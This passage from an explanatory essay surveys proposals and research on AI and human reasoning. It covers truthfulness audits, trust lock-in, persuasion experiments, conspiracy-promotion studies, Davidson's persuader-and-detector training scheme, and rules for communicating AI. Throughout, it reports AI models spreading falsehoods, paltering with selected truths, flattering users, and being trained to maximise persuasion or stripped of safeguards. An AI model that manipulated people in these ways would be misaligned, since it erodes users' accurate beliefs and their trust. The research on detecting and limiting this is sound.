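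Other funders have supported tools. FLF's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 in 2025 for 12 weeks of work on pilot projects. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 recipients from a $1 million programme that the institute runs with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation. These are mostly small, early projects, and it's too soon to expect any to have a reputation.

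Another proposal is a government body modelled on the Congressional Budget Office. Congress set up that office in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on the Office of Management and Budget, which answers to the president. Finnveden's impression is that the Congressional Budget Office has been fairly successful. A similar body for AI could advise on policy without relying on AI companies or the president. Alternatively, the government could require its AI to be neutral and honest, and have a non-partisan body check that it is.

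The United States has adopted a version of that requirement without the non-partisan body. The December 2025 memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires federal agencies to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into new contracts for language models. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the office that Congress wanted to depend on less. Each agency judges compliance, mainly from vendor documents such as a summary of the model's training and test results. It can ask for more, including bias tests, but should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. National security systems are exempt, and the memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) had passed the requirement on to its own buyers.

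The memo carries out a presidential order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". A rule that one side wrote to correct the other's bias is unlikely to reassure both sides, even if its wording is fair. The order also suggests that politicians are no longer fully behind a veil of ignorance, because they already have views about which side AI favours.

Finnveden's August essay also proposes norms for AI that does original research. Researchers should be open about how the AI reached its results, and the results should face as little formal or informal censorship as possible. Shulman worries that societies will hold the technology back where it produces knowledge that makes powerful people uncomfortable. Finnveden also thinks it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at about the same time, so that they can check one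 another.

Finnveden suggests finding out what would earn people's trust by asking officials, AI researchers, Democrats and Republicans how they would react to particular training methods, test scores or endorsements. Some groups may already trust AI too much. He warns that people are poor at predicting their reactions to vague scenarios, especially when these depend on what everyone else thinks. In December 2025, Forethought's *Design Sketches* still recommended market research into what would make people pay attention to ratings of AI systems.

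He also wants someone to make a public case, perhaps in a book, for when to trust AI and when not to. It would have to answer doubts such as the concern that AI learns from biased humans. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* describes a competition with 90 entries that partly addressed this topic. The winning essays dealt with subjects such as how to train wise AI, but they don't amount to a guide for the public.

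Such a guide could itself make people too trusting. In a forum discussion of Forethought's April 2026 essay, a commenter argued that an article about promising partial solutions should state the remaining risk, because otherwise AI company leaders might conclude that the problem was nearly solved. One of the essay's writers replied that readers don't normally mistake a list of useful steps for a complete solution. The commenter answered that this is true for well-known problems such as climate change, which readers already understand in outline. That seems right, and a sentence or two about the remaining risk would be easy to add.

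The most detailed proposal is for independent evaluators to certify or report on how truthful popular AIs are. The August essay lists what they could measure:

- the share of an AI's statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false
- the results of lie-detection tests on the AI
- how often it contradicts itself in different contexts or with different audiences
- whether it becomes more evasive, changes its tone or uses different sources when a question touches on politics or its developer's commercial interests
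- whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after talking to it about related topics.

An AI can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which truths to mention. The last measure is best suited to catching this, because it is based on what people end up believing. But it's slow, since testing each new model requires human volunteers, and it works only for questions with known answers.

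*Design Sketches* develops the idea into a proposal for a public ranking that journalists could use, but reports no results. A "flip test", for example, would swap the company or ideology in an otherwise identical question to check whether the AI's answer shifts in favour of its maker. Evaluators would vary their methods so that developers couldn't train for the test. METR and UK AISI already provide outside scrutiny, but the investigations described above concern dangerous behaviour. There doesn't yet seem to be an established certificate for whether an AI's everyday answers leave people better informed.

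### Trust lock-in

People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others have adopted. Forethought's 2026 essay calls it "trust lock-in" when this process keeps people relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust. The essay considers this more likely to happen with a mediocre tool that arrives early and, for commercial reasons, recommends itself over better rivals than with a manipulative tool that someone with an agenda presents as neutral. In *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* (2025), a piece of speculative fiction, Ozzie Gooen imagines groups stuck in self-reinforcing cycles that AIs oversee. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that the first dominant tools may become something like institutions long before anyone recognises them as such.

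This complicates the case for starting early, because the lasting advantage that Finnveden hoped a good institution would gain would also protect a bad one. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt accept that encouraging early adoption could in theory cause lock-in, but reply that some tool will be first anyway. If people who worry about lock-in hold back, someone less careful may be first.

The reply is convincing when a tool is coming soon anyway and the careful builder's version is at least decent. It's weaker when nobody else is close to building one, because a well-meant but mediocre tool could then get in the way of a better one. The reply also depends on whether users can tell how good a tool is. Forecasters build up a public track record, but Finnveden worries that people may adopt tools for conceptual research too easily, before anyone can evaluate them. He regards trust lock-in as the central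 danger for tools that track misinformation, since a widely trusted judge of what's true would have enormous influence.

One remedy is to make tools open and auditable, so that people can settle disputes about them by inspecting and testing them. Suppose 90% of users have a tool that is right 85% of the time, and a new rival is right 95% of the time. Word of mouth favours the worse tool by nine to one. But on 200 questions with known answers, the rival would get about 190 right and the incumbent about 170, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An audit that small could end the lock-in on such questions if people hear about it and care, but it would help much less with questions whose answers nobody knows.

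*Design Sketches* suggests tools that would make this kind of checking routine. Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back to its original evidence. It would also give little weight to AI answers without sources, which would encourage developers to provide sources. Reliability tracking would score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises, at a cost of between cents and hundreds of dollars per person. The other tools would add context to misleading posts and flag manipulative rhetoric.

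Forethought sees few technical obstacles to these tools, although errors could build up when one AI judgement relies on another. It expects getting people to use and trust them to be harder. Unreliable sources would have good reason to attack the ratings or set up rival ones. Most people won't seek such tools out, so Forethought suggests building them into existing platforms or giving them to experts, much as people benefit from weather satellites without looking at the data.

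The other remedy is to have the tools built by organisations that serve the public rather than profit, engagement or political influence. The 2026 essay notes that few such organisations have enough money and computing power. As a compromise, it suggests that poorer organisations with better incentives publish evaluations of the tools that richer ones build. This seems more practical, because testing a tool costs far less than building one, and published results give the builder a reason to improve it. But the evaluators would need funding that doesn't come from the companies they rate. There should also be several evaluators with different political sympathies, because a single trusted one could become as hard to replace as the tools it rates.

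## Persuasion, manipulation and the proposed defences

The more people rely on AI for information, the more someone can gain by using it to mislead them. Finnveden expects AI to become significantly better than humans at persuasion, partly because it could learn from conversations with people all over the world, which is far more practice than any politician or salesperson gets. People's beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what the AI's controllers want them to believe.

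The people who control AI systems may bias them without meaning to deceive anyone. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives the example of a company that uses something like its own profits as a training signal without recognising how this might bias the AI. If most people get their information through AI systems, changing those systems could also be much easier than winning over many separate people and organisations.

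A personal AI assistant could screen out manipulation before it reaches its owner. Finnveden thinks this may be crucial, but he worries that people could also tell the assistant to block every argument for a view they find repellent. A slave owner in 1800 might have used such a filter against abolitionists and never heard the arguments that should have changed his mind. Communities might also press their members to use a filter like this, perhaps while giving some other reason for it. Forethought points out that cults often make members cut off friends and relatives who question the group, and an assistant could have much the same effect without anyone having to end a friendship.

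Going without a filter may not be safe either. Finnveden mentions in a footnote that defending against manipulation might be harder than manipulating, in which case people would need a lot of help from their assistants.

### Measuring whether persuasion favours the truth

Persuasive AI would be much less worrying if it persuaded people mainly of true claims. Forethought's August 2024 essay calls this asymmetric persuasion and measures it by comparing how well an AI persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of any claim.

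One way to test it is to take questions with two possible answers, find people who hold the opposite view to the one the AI will defend, and have the AI argue for the right answer to 100 of them and for the wrong answer to another 100. Two imaginary models might do as follows:

| | Convinced of the right answer | Convinced of the wrong answer | Share of convinced people who are now right |
|---|---|---|---|
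| Older model | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Newer model | 90 | 80 | 53% |

The newer model is better at spreading the truth, but people it convinces have hardly any more reason to think they're right than if they had tossed a coin.

Finnveden had some grounds for optimism in August 2024, when a test called Web of Lies suggested that models were significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Later results are closer to those of the newer model in the table. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), AI discussed questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts with people who disagreed with it. The AI persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. If it had argued equally often for right and wrong answers, about 53% of the people it persuaded would have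 ended up with the right answer.

The advantage also depended on people's initial confidence. It was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their answer, and about 1 point for those who were 50% confident. The people who most needed advice were therefore about as easy to lead to the wrong answer as to the right one. People who were correct became harder to mislead as their confidence rose, but Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would still mislead 60% of those who were 90% confident.

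### How persuasive AI has become

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), is the largest study of political persuasion. It reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

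Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The most successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a much larger version of GPT-4o. The average gain was 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for models that companies had already trained heavily.

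Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Techniques such as storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Giving the AI information about the person added only 0.4 points.

The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. Overall, the fact-checks rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

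The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging for Finnveden, because it suggests an honest advocate loses little by sticking to the facts. His fear that AI will serve whoever controls it looks better founded, since someone with a modest budget could apply the training method to a free model and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

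AI has also become more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn cash prizes, but AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours studying how it had won, AI still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

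The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Normally it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much relevant information it can supply, and may be smaller in speech, where people can't skim 300 words.

### Conspiracy theories and the truth

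Conspiracy theories are a harder test than most political issues, where both sides can cite true facts, because nearly all conspiracy theories are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. Except where noted in the table, the instructions allowed the AI to lie. The table's figures are changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

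| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. The safeguards in standard GPT-4o made little difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. However, arguments against the theories produced more large changes of mind. With the unsafeguarded model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

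Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but didn't much change how well it debunked them. In about 15% of conversations, it failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as it was without the instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead, although nobody had told it to be truthful. In the group where it was supposed to raise belief, it lowered belief by 14 points.

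These results suggest that developers can create asymmetric persuasion, which is close to what Finnveden hoped. They also show that several leading developers hadn't done so. The truthful version of GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories a little by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Someone checking such an argument claim by claim may find nothing wrong with it.

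Corrections worked well. After the unsafeguarded model had promoted a theory, an AI told people in a second conversation that they had been misled and rebutted each false claim. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. Outside an experiment, there is usually no record of who heard which false claims.

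People were also more cautious about spreading the theories than about believing them. After a debunking conversation, the share who said they would publicly post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 points. After a conversation promoting it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model. The posts were only mock-ups, but if people behave this way in real life, a false belief that one person gets from AI may not spread to many others.

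### What short experiments leave open

Everyone in these experiments talked to the AI as part of a study, and usually had only a few conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot. When they contacted some of their participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Nobody knows how such effects add up over repeated conversations. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each moves them 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The total would level off at about 17 points. It could go much higher if people come to trust the AI more as they use it, or lower if they grow tired of it.

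Jones and colleagues give some reason to worry about trust. In one of their experiments, participants had four conversations with an AI that was always right or always wrong. In the fifth, the AI argued against a correct answer that they felt sure of. When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, a good track record made the later falsehood more effective. The AI misled 67% of them if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, participants didn't learn whether to trust the AI. It misled 38% if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

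Most of the longer studies deal with personal advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,400 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI that flattered them and some to one that challenged them. The effect in its title is relevant to Finnveden's fear about assistants, because people who find others tiresome after talking to an agreeable AI may hear fewer objections to their views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects on moral opinions that lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people came back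 for the follow-up.

None of these studies let an assistant control what its owner read for months or years, or let people choose an assistant that protected their beliefs. There is therefore much less evidence on belief-protecting assistants than on persuasion. The conspiracy experiments are especially uninformative about these assistants, because they recruited undecided people, who had little to protect.

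### Training AI to expose manipulation

The researcher Tom Davidson proposed a defence in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), which Finnveden recommends in both of his lists. It has four steps:

1. In a secure environment, developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements that are known to be true or false. It may use any trick that works.
2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes, in terms people can understand, the techniques that worked. A symmetric technique works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, while an asymmetric one works much better for truths.
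3. Developers train "detector" AIs to recognise these techniques, and people check a sample of the results.
4. The persuader tries again on people who now have a detector to help them. The cycle repeats until it stops finding new tricks.

Developers would never release the persuader. They would use the detectors to warn people during conversations and to train other AIs to avoid symmetric techniques. Davidson expects the cycle to encourage better arguments as well. Once detectors treat a technique as a sign of honesty, persuaders have an incentive to use it, but they can do so convincingly only when their claim is true.

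Suppose a detector flags a technique that is three times as common in deceptive arguments as in honest ones. If one argument in 20 is deceptive, a warning raises the chance of deception from 5% to about 14%, which is enough to justify checking the argument but not rejecting it.

Newer persuasion research suggests what detectors might look for. Jones and colleagues found that an AI that flattered people in its first message was more likely to persuade them, but the study didn't assign flattery at random, so flattery may not be the cause. Models defending right answers used mathematics and general principles more often than models defending wrong ones. In the political experiments, though, the most effective technique was supplying many apparent facts, which both honest and dishonest persuaders can do. A detector would therefore need to check facts as well as look for emotional appeals and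 faulty logic, and it could still miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

Davidson accepts that the method won't work on superintelligent AI, and that it may miss tricks that appear only in particular situations. It also can't catch an AI that avoids saying anything good about a group it wants to undermine, although developers could look for that by measuring the tone of its statements about different groups. A commenter on Davidson's post warned that if the research uncovered tricks that work on almost everyone, criminals, advertisers and politicians could use them too, and it isn't clear how to teach people to resist a trick without revealing it. Keeping the techniques inside the detectors would reduce this risk, but they could still leak.

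Another commenter asked whether the method would help in philosophy. They found it plausible that habits learned on checkable questions would carry over, as Finnveden hopes, but thought philosophy might partly rely on a different kind of reasoning.

The method suggests a better kind of personal assistant, which could block or label manipulative techniques regardless of the conclusion they support, while letting through well-argued cases for unwelcome views. This would protect people from manipulation without shielding their beliefs from good arguments, but only if they wanted such an assistant.

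### Aids to reasoning

Finnveden also wants AI to help people think for themselves. An assistant could check facts while people read, supply statistics for comparison, make vague claims precise and point out when a common bias may be at work. It could learn to describe other ideologies so well that the people who hold them would accept the description, and then tell the user how those people would answer an argument. This would counteract a filter that protects the user's beliefs, because the user would regularly hear the best objections to them.

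An assistant that knew its owner's opinions could also search them for contradictions, or for cases where the owner demands more evidence from one side than from the other. Finnveden credits Fin Moorhouse with the warning that resolving a contradiction can make someone's beliefs more consistent but less accurate. Suppose someone is certain that an election was rigged, and also believes that courts are usually reliable and that the courts found no fraud. Pointing out the tension doesn't tell the person which belief to give up, and someone who is surest about the rigging may decide that the judges were complicit.

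Pairing the search for contradictions with fact-checking and opposing arguments should reduce this risk, because the person would have some evidence for choosing between the beliefs. Finnveden says researchers would ideally test whether such aids help people answer difficult questions. A test could include people who start out confident in a wrong answer, since an aid might improve the average user's answers but make theirs worse.

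### Rules for AI that communicates

Individuals can't do much about an AI whose maker has been paid to mislead them, so Finnveden suggests legislation as well. He isn't sure what it should look like, but offers several ideas.

Political campaigns are a natural place to start. A law could require campaign-funded AI that talks to voters in real time to cite a source for every claim or to take the same positions with everyone. Finnveden thinks it would plausibly be good if this made campaign chatbots dull. Citations would help against invented facts but much less against true statements chosen to mislead. A consistency rule would be worth having because it would stop a campaign from promising lower rents to tenants and higher rents to landlords, though it probably wouldn't make AI much less persuasive, since personalisation added little in the political experiments. His August essay proposes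 a broader version, under which no AI could systematically contradict itself to different audiences.

Another proposal is to restrict or ban paying a company to change what its chatbot says. An airline could still buy an advertisement, but it couldn't pay for the assistant to prefer its flights when someone asks for advice. Finnveden thinks lawmakers might be able to adapt existing advertising law to such "ad-bots". This rule seems especially useful because people can't see the payment in the answer, and a regulator can look for contracts without deciding which airline is best. The rule wouldn't stop a company from favouring its own products or politics.

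He also wants people to know when they are talking to an AI. California already had some legislation requiring this when he wrote in January 2024, and proposals for "watermarking" would put a detectable mark on AI content. Disclosure matters for scams and fake grassroots campaigns, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to make people harder to persuade. In one of Jones and colleagues' studies, participants weren't told whether their adviser was human. Of those who had talked to an AI, 94% worked out that it was one, and the AI was still more persuasive than the human advisers, at 83% to 65%.

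Finnveden would test possible laws much as Shulman would test rules of argument, by checking whether AI can still plant false beliefs while obeying them. He would also check how much the laws reduce AI's usefulness for honest purposes. The experiment in which GPT-4o was told to be truthful was in effect such a test, and the rule did well on both measures. But the rule was only an instruction in GPT-4o's prompt, and anyone who wanted to mislead people would leave it out.

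Making truthfulness a legal duty would close that gap, but someone would have to decide what counts as false. Finnveden thinks a ban on blatant falsehoods by AI could be good if its enforcers were reasonable and the threshold for "blatant" were high enough, but very bad if it were used to push political agendas. A government could use it to punish developers whose models contradicted official claims, and cautious developers might then train their models to repeat those claims. The rules on payment, disclosure and consistency are harder to abuse in this way, because officials can enforce them without ruling on what is true.
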